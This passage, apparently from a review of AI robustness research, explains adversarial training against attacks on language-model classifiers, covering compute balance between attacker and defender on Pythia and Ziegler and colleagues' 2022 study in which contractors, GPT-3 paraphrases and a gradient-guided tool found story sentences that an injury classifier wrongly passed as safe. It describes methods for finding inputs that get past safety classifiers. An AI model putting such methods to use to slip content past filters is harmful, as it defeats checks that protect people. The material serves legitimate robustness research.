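For Pythia on the spam task, Howe and colleagues calculated how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. At every model size, doubling the training compute less than doubled the compute the attacker needed, so the attacker gains if both sides double their compute. Larger models shifted the balance towards the defender, and Howe and colleagues suggest that very large ones might eventually need more compute to attack than to defend, though this extrapolates well beyond the sizes they tested. They also note that training on perturbations of a model's internal vectors, which takes less compute than GCG, could change the balance.

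### Training on failures found by people

A token search can check whether the classifier's answer has changed, but not whether the new text still deserves the old label. If the attack is allowed to write any text, a person has to check the label. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) therefore had people look for the classifier's failures.

Their classifier read a three-sentence extract from a story and a proposed next sentence, and judged whether the new sentence injured a character. The goal was to block every injury, so a failure was an injury that the classifier passed as safe. After ordinary training, they added examples from three sources in turn:

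- **People working unaided.** Contractors wrote stories and saw the classifier's score for each. They could submit a story if they thought it contained an injury and the score was below 0.05.
- **Automatic paraphrases.** The language model GPT-3 reworded those stories, and the researchers kept only versions that the classifier passed as safe.
- **People with a tool.** The tool highlighted the tokens with the largest gradients and suggested replacements, sorted by how much they lowered the score. The contractor decided which replacements made sense.

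The tool used the gradient of the word vectors for guidance and left a person to write a valid sentence. Other contractors then labelled all the examples.

| Source | Training examples | Labelled as injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stories | 166,210 | 10% |
| People working unaided | 1,492 | 46% |
| Automatic paraphrases | 12,514 | 21% |
| People with a tool | 4,904 | 62% |

By these percentages, unaided people supplied about 690 injuries that the classifier had missed, compared with about 2,600 from paraphrasing and about 3,000 from people with the tool. Paraphrasing produced many more examples from the contractors' work with little extra effort, but four in five contained no injury. Finding 3,000 failures with the tool would take about 650 hours at 13 minutes each, the average for the original classifier.

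To compare the sources fairly, Ziegler and colleagues kept the training set the same size by removing one ordinary story for each example they added. New failures took longer to find after each source was added, and the average time roughly doubled after all three. It rose from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool and from 20 minutes to 44 without it, although the 44-minute figure is uncertain (95% interval 31 to 67). Because each classifier also trained on all the earlier sources, the experiment can't show what paraphrases or tool-assisted examples would achieve alone.

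Inputs found to fool the final classifier fooled the earlier ones nearly as often. This suggests that they exploited old weaknesses that training had not yet removed, rather than new ones it had created.

Performance on ordinary stories didn't change measurably. The original and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries, at a threshold so strict that they also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. With so few misses, the test couldn't have detected a modest improvement.

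The times also depend on who is searching. The contractors mostly found borderline cases when they attacked the final classifier, such as a sentence that only implies someone has died. Members of the research team used the same tool with different strategies and found descriptions of direct injuries that the classifier labeled safe.
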